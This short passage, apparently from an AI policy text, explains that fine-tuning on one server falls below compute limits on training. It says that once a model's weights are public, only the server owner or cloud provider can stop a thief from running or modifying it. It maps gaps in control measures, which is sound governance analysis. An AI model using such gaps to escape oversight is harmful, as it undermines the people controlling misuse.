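Fine-tuning on a single server uses too little computing to fall under any of the limits on training. The last two controls can keep a thief from getting the model to fine-tune, but only if its weights are not already public. If anyone can download the model, only the server's owner and, if the server is rented, the cloud company can stop the thief from running or modifying it there.
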